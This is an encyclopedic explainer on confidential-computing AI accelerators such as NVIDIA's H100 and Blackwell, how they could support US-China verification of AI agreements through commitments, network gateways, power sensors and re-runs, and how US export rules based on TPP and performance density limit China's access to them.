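# US export controls and China's access to confidential-computing accelerators for AI verification

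## What is a confidential-computing accelerator?

A confidential-computing accelerator is a chip that runs the large parallel calculations used in artificial intelligence while keeping the data and code secret from the machine's owner, and that can prove to a remote party that it is doing so. The first was the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) from the American company NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute*, an index of the company's technical posts, dates early access to the feature to July 2023 and general availability to April 2024.

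Some proposals for verifying an AI agreement between the United States and China depend on confidential-computing accelerators. Each country would let the other run agreed tests on its secret models, inside machines that neither can look into. But US export rules restrict the sale of the H100 and its successors to China. How much these restrictions affect verification depends first on what the chips do.

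### Data in use

Encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but ordinary processors cannot calculate with encrypted numbers, so the data must be decrypted in memory before any work begins. Whoever controls the machine can then read it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists the data exposed when a company runs a language model on someone else's hardware: the prompt, the generated text, the model's working memory of the conversation, and the weights (the numbers that make up the model). Possible readers include the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones), another customer on the same machine, and a person with physical access.

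A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor whose hardware prevents outside access to a protected program's memory, even by the machine's operator or the hypervisor. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) cites the definition of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body within the Linux Foundation, which requires a TEE to be both hardware-based and "attested". Attestation is necessary because a remote customer cannot see whether the isolation is switched on, and needs evidence from the hardware before sending anything secret. The operator can still shut the machine down, so a TEE does not guarantee that the work will finish.

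### Inside an H100, step by step

Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, describes how NVIDIA burns a different private key into the fuses of every H100 at the factory, keeps the matching public key, and destroys all other copies of the private key. The fused key and the circuitry that checks the chip's firmware form the hardware root of trust, and every later proof depends on it. Anyone with a copy of the private key could write a program that passes for a genuine H100. NVIDIA says that no other copies survive, but customers cannot check this from outside the company.

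The machine's operator chooses whether the H100 runs in confidential mode, and a change takes effect only after a reset. According to NVIDIA's introduction to the feature, the firmware first wipes the chip's memory and internal state, then sets up a hardware firewall, and only then opens the connection to the host. The chip accepts only firmware with NVIDIA's signature ("secure boot") and records cryptographic fingerprints of its firmware and settings as it starts ("measured boot"). It also turns off its performance counters, which an observer might use to infer something about the data. A separate developer mode turns the counters back on, but the chip then reports that it is in this mode and fails the remote check (NVIDIA 2025, release notes), so the operator cannot hide the choice.

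In confidential mode, the firmware sets aside a protected region of the accelerator's memory, and firewalls block the host processor and neighboring accelerators from accessing it. The accelerator processes unencrypted data there at its normal speed. NVIDIA leaves this memory unencrypted because it sits in the same package as the accelerator's own processor, where common tapping tools do not reach. Nertney says sophisticated physical attacks are outside the design's scope.

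Data still have to get in and out. The host and the H100 first agree on a shared session key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a standard method by which two parties derive a common secret over a line that others can overhear. Each transfer then takes the same route:

1. The protected program on the host encrypts the data and places them in a "bounce buffer", a stretch of ordinary memory that anyone on the machine can read.
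2. The H100 copies the encrypted data into its protected region, decrypts them and checks a tag that exposes any alteration.
3. Results travel back the same way in reverse.

Both ends also count messages and vary the encryption with the count, so an attacker who records a valid message and resends it gets only an error. Commands to the chip go through the same encryption as data.

Remote attestation is a signed statement by the chip of what it is and what firmware it runs, which can be checked from a distance. The customer's software (the "relying party" in Nertney's account) picks a random number of at least 128 bits and sends it to the chip. The H100 puts this number into a report along with the fingerprints from its boot, so that an old report can't be passed off as current. It signs the report with an attestation key that it derives again at each full reset. The fused identity key signs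 a certificate for the attestation key, and further certificates link the identity key to NVIDIA's root certificate.

A checker follows this chain upward, confirming the signatures, checking whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate, and comparing the fingerprints with a reference list that NVIDIA publishes for each chip model and driver version. Normally NVIDIA's online service runs the check and returns a signed verdict, to which customers can add their own conditions. Customers can also run the check locally on an isolated network, but they risk using an out-of-date revocation list and still rely on a certificate chain that ends at NVIDIA.

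### Why the host processor needs a TEE of its own

An accelerator cannot run a test alone. The host's central processor (CPU) loads the files, runs the driver and the customer's program, and sends the accelerator instructions. It also holds one end of the encrypted channel. With an ordinary CPU, the operator could copy the model or the session key out of host memory despite the H100's defenses.

For confidential computing, NVIDIA requires a CPU that can run a confidential virtual machine. This is a complete virtual computer, with its own operating system, whose memory the hypervisor cannot read. Intel calls its version Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. Both encrypt the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never receives and detect tampering with that memory.

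The second reason, which may matter more for verification, is that the accelerator's report covers NVIDIA's firmware and driver and the chip's configuration, but not the program that the customer wants to run. Evidence about that program comes from the CPU, which fingerprints the virtual machine at launch and signs the result. Asad and Grunseid describe the complete proof as a TDX statement about the virtual machine plus NVIDIA's report on the accelerator. A verification plan therefore has to obtain a server with both a suitable CPU and a suitable accelerator, and whoever relies on that server has to trust two manufacturers.

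### From one accelerator to many

Large models do not fit on one accelerator, and hardware generations differ in how they protect data passing between accelerators. NVIDIA links the accelerators within a server through NVLink, which is much faster than the PCIe bus that connects them to the CPU. The original H100 design of 2023 also encrypted NVLink traffic, using additional bounce buffers that reduced its speed. For eight-GPU servers of the Hopper generation (which includes the H100 and H200), NVIDIA later adopted a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight accelerators and the four switches between them to one confidential virtual machine. When it announced the mode, NVIDIA said that it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance and had extended attestation to the switches.

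A Hopper server encrypts data moving between the CPU and an accelerator, but not data moving between accelerators. Software on the host still cannot access the unencrypted data, but someone able to tap the connections on the circuit board could. According to the August 2025 release notes, a virtual machine in the full confidential mode could have only one Hopper accelerator. Protected PCIe also could not change encryption keys during operation, so users had to restart the virtual machine to get new ones. The same notes list firmware versions for the H800 and H20, two Hopper models for the Chinese market, alongside those for the H100 and H200.

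Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, added encryption circuits to NVLink to protect data moving between accelerators. Software support came later, and in August 2025 NVIDIA still supported only one Blackwell accelerator per virtual machine. A user later confirmed in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that servers with eight B200s worked under a newer driver. By July 2026 NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* described encrypted NVLink across up to eight B200 or B300 accelerators as a supported feature.

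Confidential computing becomes less convenient beyond roughly eight accelerators. Accelerators in different servers normally exchange data directly over the network, but confidential mode blocks this on both Hopper and Blackwell. Data must instead go from the accelerator to its server's CPU, across to the other server's CPU, and then to the accelerator there, using the slow encrypted path between accelerator and CPU at both ends. Asad and Grunseid explain this route but did not measure its effect on performance. For the next generation, Rubin, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a single protected domain of 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs.

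### How much speed it costs

Calculation inside the chip runs about as fast in confidential mode as it does otherwise. The slowdown is in communication, and much of it comes from sending commands rather than bulk data. Asad and Grunseid found that a single command to start a small calculation on a B200 took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 microseconds without it. Generating one token (a word or piece of a word) can take close to 200 such commands. In a synthetic test with 181 of them, each step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode. When the programmers recorded the whole sequence beforehand and submitted it as one command, each step took 1.04 times as long.

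Results for complete models differ accordingly. The table draws on Asad and Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai; NVIDIA's test of July 2026; and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), from Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym. All three used Intel TDX on the host. "Patched" means that the serving software, SGLang, was modified for confidential mode.

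| Hardware | Model and workload | Cost of confidential mode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% less throughput | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% less throughput | Wang and colleagues |
| One B200, unpatched | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, patched | Qwen2.5-72B, 1 to 32 requests at once | under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
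| Four B200s, patched | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once, long answers | about 1.5% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, patched | the same | about 3% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| HGX B300 server, patched | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% less throughput | NVIDIA |
| Eight B200s | training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | steps 13% longer | Asad and Grunseid |
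| Eight B200s | the same, 8-bit numbers | steps 24% longer | Asad and Grunseid |

Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7 and 21.1 percent for the first two rows because they divide the loss by confidential throughput. The table divides it by normal throughput, as the other two sources do. They did not trace the cause of the slowdown, and they ran with the host's secure boot off, so their results are better evidence of speed than of how a complete security configuration works. NVIDIA's headline claims "98%" of normal performance, but its own measurements average a loss of about 3 percent for prompts of 8,192 tokens and about 5 percent for prompts of 1,024.

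Software accounts for most of the spread. Unpatched SGLang waits for each new token to cross the encrypted channel before it starts on the next, which leaves the accelerator idle in the meantime. When a model runs on several accelerators, encrypting NVLink causes a second slowdown that no patch removes. It cut the speed of joint operations by about 10 percent. This slowdown is greatest when a model reads a prompt and smallest while it writes. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s, the loss fell from 14.4 percent for answers of 256 tokens to 1.1 percent for answers of 2,048. A test with thousands of multiple-choice questions, each with a one-letter answer, would be at the high end of this range.

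Some reported overheads are higher. Tinfoil (2026), a confidential-computing vendor, reports that confidential computing on Blackwell increases the delay between tokens by about 1 percent to more than 100 percent, with the largest increases when there are few simultaneous requests, and reduces training performance by 18 to 32 percent. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin et al., 2024), an early benchmark, reports an overhead below 7 percent for most typical queries and near zero for a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model on one H100. People still cite it, but it predates the current software and covers only single accelerators.

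Loading a model is slow in every version. NVIDIA reported about 4 gigabytes per second for encrypted transfers between CPU and H100, so filling the chip's 80 gigabytes takes about 20 seconds, but this happens only once per session. For a verification test that runs for hours, even the 39 percent case would be only a nuisance, since the parties can wait, add machines or patch the software. Training in confidential mode is a more serious problem.

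### A test between two parties

Suppose company A has a secret model, and inspector B has 200 secret questions about a dangerous skill. B wants to know how many the model answers correctly. A will not hand over the weights, and B will not hand over the questions because A could then train the model to fail them. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) separates the roles of model owner, data owner and compute provider. In this example, A owns the model, B owns the data, and either A or an outsider could provide the compute. Each step uses a function that exists on current hardware.

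1. A and B agree on a short test program. Both read its source code, build the same virtual-machine image from it, and note the image's fingerprint.
2. The operator starts the image on a server with a TDX or SEV-SNP processor and an accelerator in confidential mode. The program creates a fresh pair of keys, and the CPU includes the public one in its signed statement.
3. A and B each send a random number and receive the two reports, one from the CPU and one from the accelerator. Each checks that the certificates are genuine, that confidential mode is on, and that the fingerprint is the one from step 1. If anything is off, they stop, and no secret has left its owner.
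4. A encrypts the model, and B the questions, so that only the program in the enclave can open them.
5. The program runs the model on the questions, grades the answers and prints one line: 163 out of 200, with fingerprints of the model file and the question file. It signs the line with its private key.
6. The operator shuts the virtual machine down. The accelerator resets and wipes its memory.

B now knows that the model scored 81.5 percent but has not seen any of its weights. A has not seen any of the questions, even if the server is in A's building. Either of them can show the signed line to a third party, who can check it against the reports from step 3.

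Most of the difficulty is in designing the test program, because the hardware protects any program the parties approve, including a bad one. If the program printed the model's answers in full, A could guess the questions from them. Even a score alone reveals some information if B can run the test repeatedly with one question at a time, so the program needs a minimum number of questions and a limit on repeats. The signature covers only the file that A loaded, so the server could not detect that A had supplied a weaker model than the one it uses.

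## What would joint verification require of chips in China?

The one gap left by the test between A and B was that A could load a weaker model than the one it uses. States would face the same gap on a larger scale, since either China or the United States could hand over a harmless model for testing while training a forbidden one elsewhere in the same building. A verification plan therefore has to tie the files that inspectors test to the work that the data centers actually did.

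*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) sets out a design for joint verification. The Prover has to show that it is keeping the agreement, and the Verifier checks that it is. The Prover does its ordinary AI work in a data center on its own territory. A neutral data center, which a third party controls and both sides inspect, later checks the records of that work. In a mutual agreement each state is both Prover and Verifier, so American data centers would come under the same scheme.

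Only the neutral site strictly needs confidential-computing accelerators. China's own data centers could do without them if other equipment reliably recorded the work, but most of that equipment does not exist yet.

### From the Prover's data center to the neutral one

Cryptographic commitments link the two sites. A commitment is a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. A hash function such as SHA-256 can make one by turning a file of any length into 256 bits. Changing a single number in the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different file with the same string. So if China gives the United States the string for a model in March and presents the model in June, a machine can recompute the string and confirm that it is the same model.

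The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Inspectors from both sides examine the hardware in both data centers and leave cameras and other sensors behind to detect tampering. They also set up a "digital perimeter" around each site, so that no data can cross the boundary unnoticed.
2. The Prover trains or runs its models in its own data center. Equipment there computes commitments to the code, the inputs and the outputs, and the Verifier receives them. The Prover keeps the full records to itself.
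3. Later, the Prover sends the records in encrypted form to the neutral data center, and the Verifier sends its secret tests.
4. A program that both sides have read recomputes the commitments from the records. If they differ from the ones in step 2, the Prover has changed something.
5. The program runs the tests on the records and gives both sides the result.
6. The neutral data center deletes the secret data in a way that both sides can check.

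The digital perimeter can be a complete air gap, with couriers bringing encrypted data and the keys separately. It can also be a gateway that encrypts everything leaving the building with one key from each side, so that neither side can read a stolen copy alone.

The design works only for rules that a program can apply to digital files. Harack and colleagues also doubt that it can handle models that use outside tools such as the internet, because these models could carry data in and out. That would exclude much of what AI agents now do. The commitments also cover only the data centers under inspection, so finding secret ones still requires satellites and intelligence agencies.

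### Which site needs confidential computing

In steps 4 and 5 the Prover's model and the Verifier's tests are on the same machine, as in the test between A and B, and each side needs protection from the other. In step 2 the machine holds only the Prover's secrets, which the Prover has no reason to hide from itself. The Verifier needs assurance at that point that the commitments are honest and complete, and confidential computing is only one way to get it. Harack and colleagues conclude in a footnote that confidential computing is strictly necessary only at the verification facility.

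The neutral site's task has a small precedent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The partners had little reason to attack each other's hardware, so the pilot is weak evidence about how such evaluations would work between rival states.

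If the Prover's accelerators support confidential computing, its servers can make the commitments themselves. They sign statements about the code they run, and the code adds hashes of its inputs and outputs. This route uses hardware already on sale and gives the closest view of the computation, but it would require the most from China. Every accelerator in an inspected data center would need the feature, and Baker and colleagues envision clusters of thousands of chips working for months. China might have to remove chips without adequate security.

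For the Prover's own site, though, Baker and colleagues require less than full confidential computing. They ask for secure boot, as on the H100, and a private key that the Prover cannot read. The chip's approved system software would log its work and sign the log. Tampering with secure boot must at least leave evidence. Confidential computing would help but is not essential, so an accelerator with good secure boot and no TEE could serve in a Chinese data center.

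No current chip meets all the requirements of joint verification. The operator of an H100 can switch confidential mode off at the next reset, so a series of valid attestations does not prove that the chip did nothing else in between. Baker and colleagues outline a logging system without such gaps. It would need secure boot that the operator cannot turn off and software, not yet written, that recognizes a model or dataset even when the Prover has disguised it.

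### Commitments made by network hardware

The second route requires nothing of the accelerators. Inspected network devices copy the traffic, keep the full copy for the Prover and send hashes of it to the Verifier. These devices can be much simpler than AI chips and can come from older production lines that both sides can inspect. Harack and colleagues think that focused work could produce off-chip devices in as little as several months, but say that the cost and difficulty of installing a network scheme at scale are largely unknown.

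Accelerators that work together exchange too much data for such devices to record it all, so the practical place for the devices is the boundary of the data center or of each pod (a group of dozens to hundreds of accelerators). The Verifier then has to infer what happened inside a pod from what went in and came out.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) supplies many of the missing details. It describes a gateway for every line between a data center and the outside world. To keep the Prover from hiding messages in the traffic, the gateway first overwrites the free fields in each packet's header with random numbers that the two sides generate jointly, and holds packets briefly so that it can release them on a fixed schedule. A processor then hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the Verifier over an optical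 fiber. A passive splitter on the fiber gives the Prover a copy of the light signal, so the Prover can confirm that only hashes went out. Each side relies on some of the components and watches the rest through splitters, so there is no processor that both have to trust.

Storage is affordable even on wasteful assumptions. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 Hopper accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with a 200-byte message and a hash for every token. In a year the Verifier would collect about 200 petabytes of hashes and the Prover about 1,260 petabytes of records. The Prover's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. In practice, each message should contain at least ten tokens. If each token were hashed separately, the Verifier could identify it by hashing all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and looking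 up the match.

The model's answers are a more serious weakness. Rounding can make the same calculation give slightly different results from one run to the next, so a checker has to tolerate small deviations, and a Prover could hide about 0.1 bits of information per token in them. Across 200,000 accelerators at full capacity, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. The gateway also cannot detect a secret training run inside the data center, though it does make the results hard to get out.

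Cankaya and colleagues have not built the gateway. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical line at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits. They note that other groups have built traffic-cleaning devices fast enough for such lines, and they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Reading the power supply

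Sensors on the power supply could cover the gap inside the data center, because an accelerator cannot train a model without drawing current. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues wrote that even detailed power data was not yet enough to reliably identify what a chip was doing. In 2026, researchers managed this for single chips in laboratory tests.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. The disguise that was hardest to detect trained only a small set of added weights and mixed these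 brief updates with real inference. A classifier trained only on the other three disguises detected it between 48 and 88 percent of the time (a 95 percent uncertainty range). Adding a rule that looks for the short power dip during an update raised the detection rate to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

A Verifier who trains a classifier on known tricks may miss a new one. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore recorded only the permitted work on an H200 and flagged anything that looked different. This monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But when Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows from the reference recording that set the alarm threshold, the monitor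 stopped detecting one of the disguises and gave no sign of the fault. Testing the monitor with known training did not reveal the fault either, because it still flagged that training. Inspectors would therefore need complete control of the machine while they made the recording. The AI model in this test was also tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts the disguise to the detector.

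Detecting AI training from a whole data center's power use has so far been tested only in simulation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for the regular rhythm of training steps in the facility's total power. With a meter that takes at least two readings per second, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. An operator who greatly varied the work in each step could hide training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs over a full day. In small-scale training, this disguise required 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same model quality.

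Harack and colleagues warn that reading a GPU's power 1,000 times per second can leak data even when the GPU is using confidential computing. Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million readings per second, and Kimpson about 200,000, so the Prover would probably insist on having such recordings analyzed inside the neutral data center. The Prover could much more easily accept a facility meter that takes two readings per second.

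None of these tests identified which model or data a chip was using. Power sensors can help show that the Prover's declaration is complete, but the Verifier still needs commitments to know what the declared work was.

### Running the work again

A commitment proves that the Prover has not changed a record since committing to it, but not that the recorded data and code produced the recorded model. One way to check this is to repeat part of the calculation. Baker and colleagues propose doing so in small "trusted clusters" that both sides can physically secure. These clusters would re-run samples of the declared work, while sensors in the main data center would show whether the declared work accounts for all the computation its chips could have done.

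*Trusting What You Cannot See* (March 2026) shows how to divide the work for such checks. Its system, AFTUNE, is designed for a commercial customer who pays a company to adapt or run a secret model. AFTUNE splits the model's layers into blocks, records the data passing between blocks at each step, and gives the customer hashes of these records. The customer can later choose any block and step to check. The main computation needs no TEE, so the same division would suit a Chinese data center with ordinary accelerators, although states have more resources for cheating than a cloud company does.

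A calculation can be repeated exactly only under the same conditions, which according to Cankaya and colleagues include the same hardware, low-level software and grouping of requests. A neutral data center of H200s could not exactly reproduce work from Huawei's Ascend accelerators. It would need Ascends too, or software that imitates them, but so far such software imitates only individual components of NVIDIA chips. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting the matching chips behind network taps so that the Verifier does not have to trust the chips.

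It is less clear whether the trusted cluster needs confidential computing. Harack and colleagues treat it as a strict requirement for the verification facility, while Baker and colleagues describe the trusted clusters in terms of physical security. Two states could in principle guard an ordinary server together and wipe it afterwards, but anyone who controlled its software could read both sides' secrets in the meantime. Confidential mode removes that risk, but the guards would still be needed because NVIDIA's design is not meant to stop sophisticated physical attacks.

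The table compares the methods. The missing pieces come mostly from Baker and colleagues' list of open problems.

| Method | What it could replace | What is still missing | Confidential-computing accelerators in Chinese data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing at the Prover's site | Separate recording devices | A log that the operator cannot interrupt; recognition of disguised models and data | Needed throughout |
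| Network taps | Commitments signed by the chips | Working devices; software to show from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work | Not needed, though the strongest versions require new hardware next to the chips |
| Power sensors | Chip logs as evidence that no undeclared work took place | Tests on real data centers; reliable predictions of the power each workload should draw | Not needed |
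| Re-running samples | Chip statements that a result came from the declared code and data | Trusted clusters; tests for code designed to fool a partial re-run | Not needed |

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could circumvent all of these technical methods until much more research is done. They would add whistleblower programs, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, none of which requires special chips.

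### How large would the enclave be?

A verification enclave is the set of machines on which the two sides run the agreed tests. Its size depends mainly on whether they only query a finished model or also re-run some of its training.

Memory determines the minimum number of chips needed to question a model. A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each fills about 1 terabyte. A standard server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory (141 per chip), which leaves 128 gigabytes for the model's working memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the same model would need at least 15 H200s, and so two servers, which in confidential mode can exchange data only by the slow route through their CPUs.

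Re-running training takes far more computation. Suppose the original run used 5 × 10²⁶ operations and the enclave repeats 0.1 percent of it, or 5 × 10²³. An H100 can perform roughly 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and it is reasonable to assume that real training achieves 40 percent of that. One chip would then need 5 × 10²³ ÷ (0.4 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴), or about 1.26 billion seconds. That is about 14,600 chip-days, or 490 chips for a month. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 13 to 24 percent for training in confidential mode, which would raise the total to between 16,500 and 18,100 chip-days.

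The result changes in proportion to the share of the run that the enclave repeats:

| Share repeated | Chip-days | H100s needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,460 | 49 |
| 0.1% | 14,600 | 490 |
| 1% | 146,000 | 4,900 |

The chance of catching a cheat depends on the number of records sampled at random, not on their share of the total. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* samples find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 samples have a 96 percent chance of detecting false reporting when 0.1 percent of records are false. If only 0.01 percent are false, the same formula gives 27 percent.

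The number of chip-days needed depends on how finely the Verifier can divide the run. If training took 100,000 steps, 3,200 whole steps would be 3.2 percent of the run, and checking them would take about 468,000 chip-days. If the Prover also recorded the data passing between 32 blocks of layers, as in AFTUNE, the run would divide into 3.2 million pieces, and 3,200 of them would be the 0.1 percent assumed above. The Prover would have to store the extra data.

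Smaller pieces also need less memory. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the machine stores more than the weights, so a trillion-parameter model would fill at least 114 H200s. If the model were split into 32 blocks, each block would fit on four H200s. Separate eight-accelerator servers could then check different blocks without exchanging data, and 61 servers would finish in a month.

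Many of these chips might not need confidential computing. A re-run involves only the Prover's secrets, so ordinary accelerators behind network taps could do it if the taps work as Cankaya and colleagues hope. The Verifier's secret tests do need protection, but for a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits they could run on the single server with eight H200s. If China instead had to make its commitments through confidential computing, the original training run would have to use protected chips. At the same speed, that run would occupy about 146,000 H100s for 100 days.

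## Which accelerators do US export rules keep out of China?

A neutral data center in China would need a US license even for a single server of eight H200s that could be used to query a trillion-parameter model. US rules control the H200 because of its speed, regardless of whether it supports confidential computing.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control exports of AI accelerators. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods in which each entry has an export control classification number (ECCN). Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them, so a server needs a license just as a loose accelerator does. Apart from a few license exceptions, BIS requires a license for every shipment of these goods to countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5),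 including China.

### How BIS measures a chip

The thresholds of entry 3A090 date from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They rest mainly on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

A chip running an AI model mostly multiplies pairs of numbers and adds each product to a running total. MacTOPS is the maximum number of these multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula includes a 2 because each step counts as two operations. Manufacturers count the same way in their data sheets, so TPP is the advertised number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

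Advertised speeds often assume "sparse" calculation, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. BIS counts only the "dense" speed, measured without skipping any. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits it performs half as many operations per second, on numbers twice as long, so the TPP is the same. The H20, which NVIDIA designed for China, performs about 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 2,370.

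With a limit on TPP alone, a manufacturer could sell several small chips in place of one large one. BIS therefore also uses "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. (Only silicon with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind in advanced chips, counts toward the area.) Entry 3A090 has a paragraph .a for the most powerful chips and a paragraph .b for somewhat weaker ones. For chips sold for data centers, the thresholds work out as follows:

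| TPP | In 3A090.a if density is | In 3A090.b if density is | Outside 3A090 if density is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | – | – | any value |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 5.92 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | below 3.2 |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 1.6 to under 5.92 | below 1.6 |
| 4,800 or more | any value | – | – |

Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers escape the entry if their TPP is below 4,800.

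The H100's TPP is more than three times the highest threshold, so its density does not matter. The H20 narrowly misses the thresholds. Its die is about 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of 2.9. If NVIDIA had made it 2 percent faster, its TPP would have passed 2,400, where a density of 2.9 would have put it in paragraph .b.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since revised paragraph .a of the entry in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), and chip factories now have to presume that certain advanced chips belong there unless they can show otherwise. The numbers in the table still appear to be current. The newest BIS rule dates from November 2026, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists no new thresholds among its significant changes.

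### Does any control depend on confidential computing?

None of these thresholds concerns protected memory, attestation or a TEE. If the US controlled confidential computing itself, it would probably do so under the encryption entries of the control list, because confidential-computing accelerators contain circuits that encrypt data and the US has controlled exports of encryption products for decades.

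In 2023 BIS extended the encryption entries to AI chips by adding paragraphs ending in ".z" to several parts of the list. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) names five in the encryption category: 5A002.z, 5A004.z and 5A992.z for equipment, and 5D002.z and 5D992.z for software. Without these paragraphs, a fast AI chip with encryption circuits might count as an encryption product, and its exporter could argue that entry 3A090 did not apply. Under the .z paragraphs, the exporter needs the same license either way.

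The .z paragraphs still depend on speed. Under a note to 3A090, they cover products that meet the 3A090 parameters or contain a chip that does. Adding encryption to a slow chip therefore does not bring it under a .z paragraph, and an H100 would still fall under 3A090 if its encryption were removed.

The older paragraphs of the encryption entries cover products based on what the products encrypt, and a manufacturer may have to classify or report an accelerator under them. These paragraphs did not stop NVIDIA from selling the H800 and the H20 in China, even though its release notes list both among the chips with confidential-computing firmware. NVIDIA could ship the H20 without a license until April 2025, a year after it made confidential computing generally available.

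The loss of confidential computing is therefore a side effect of controls on computing power. Policymakers also described their aim in terms of computing. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) quotes Jake Sullivan, then US national security advisor, on advanced logic and memory chips: "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

A chip with all of the H100's protections and a seventh of its speed can fall outside 3A090 and could still do part of an enclave's work. The number of chips needed to query a finished model depends on their memory, which TPP does not count. Eleven H20s, with 96 gigabytes each, could hold a trillion parameters at 8 bits, with little room to spare. But repeating 0.1 percent of the training run in the earlier example within a month would take about 3,300 H20s instead of 490 H100s, assuming that both chips achieve the same share of their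 peak speed.

### What China could buy from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created entries 3A090 and 4A090 on October 7, 2022, and the rule took effect in stages that month, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). At first, the rule covered only chips that had a processing performance of at least 4,800, calculated much as TPP is now, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The H100 exceeded both limits.

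NVIDIA responded with the H800. It calculated as fast as the H100, but NVIDIA reduced the speed of its NVLink connections from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, which kept it below the second limit. Chinese companies could buy it without a license.

A year later, BIS dropped the speed of data exchange as a criterion and introduced performance density, according to Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules* (2023). With a TPP of about 15,800, the H800 fell under paragraph .a, so NVIDIA could no longer sell it in China without a license. The change took effect on November 17, 2023.

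On the same day BIS began to require licenses for companies based in China and the other D:5 countries wherever they operate, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needs one too. In January 2025 BIS moved this requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the system's new requirements. This made it unclear whether these subsidiaries still needed licenses. BIS guidance in June 2026 confirmed that they do, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports. The reversal did not relax the controls on shipments to China itself, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

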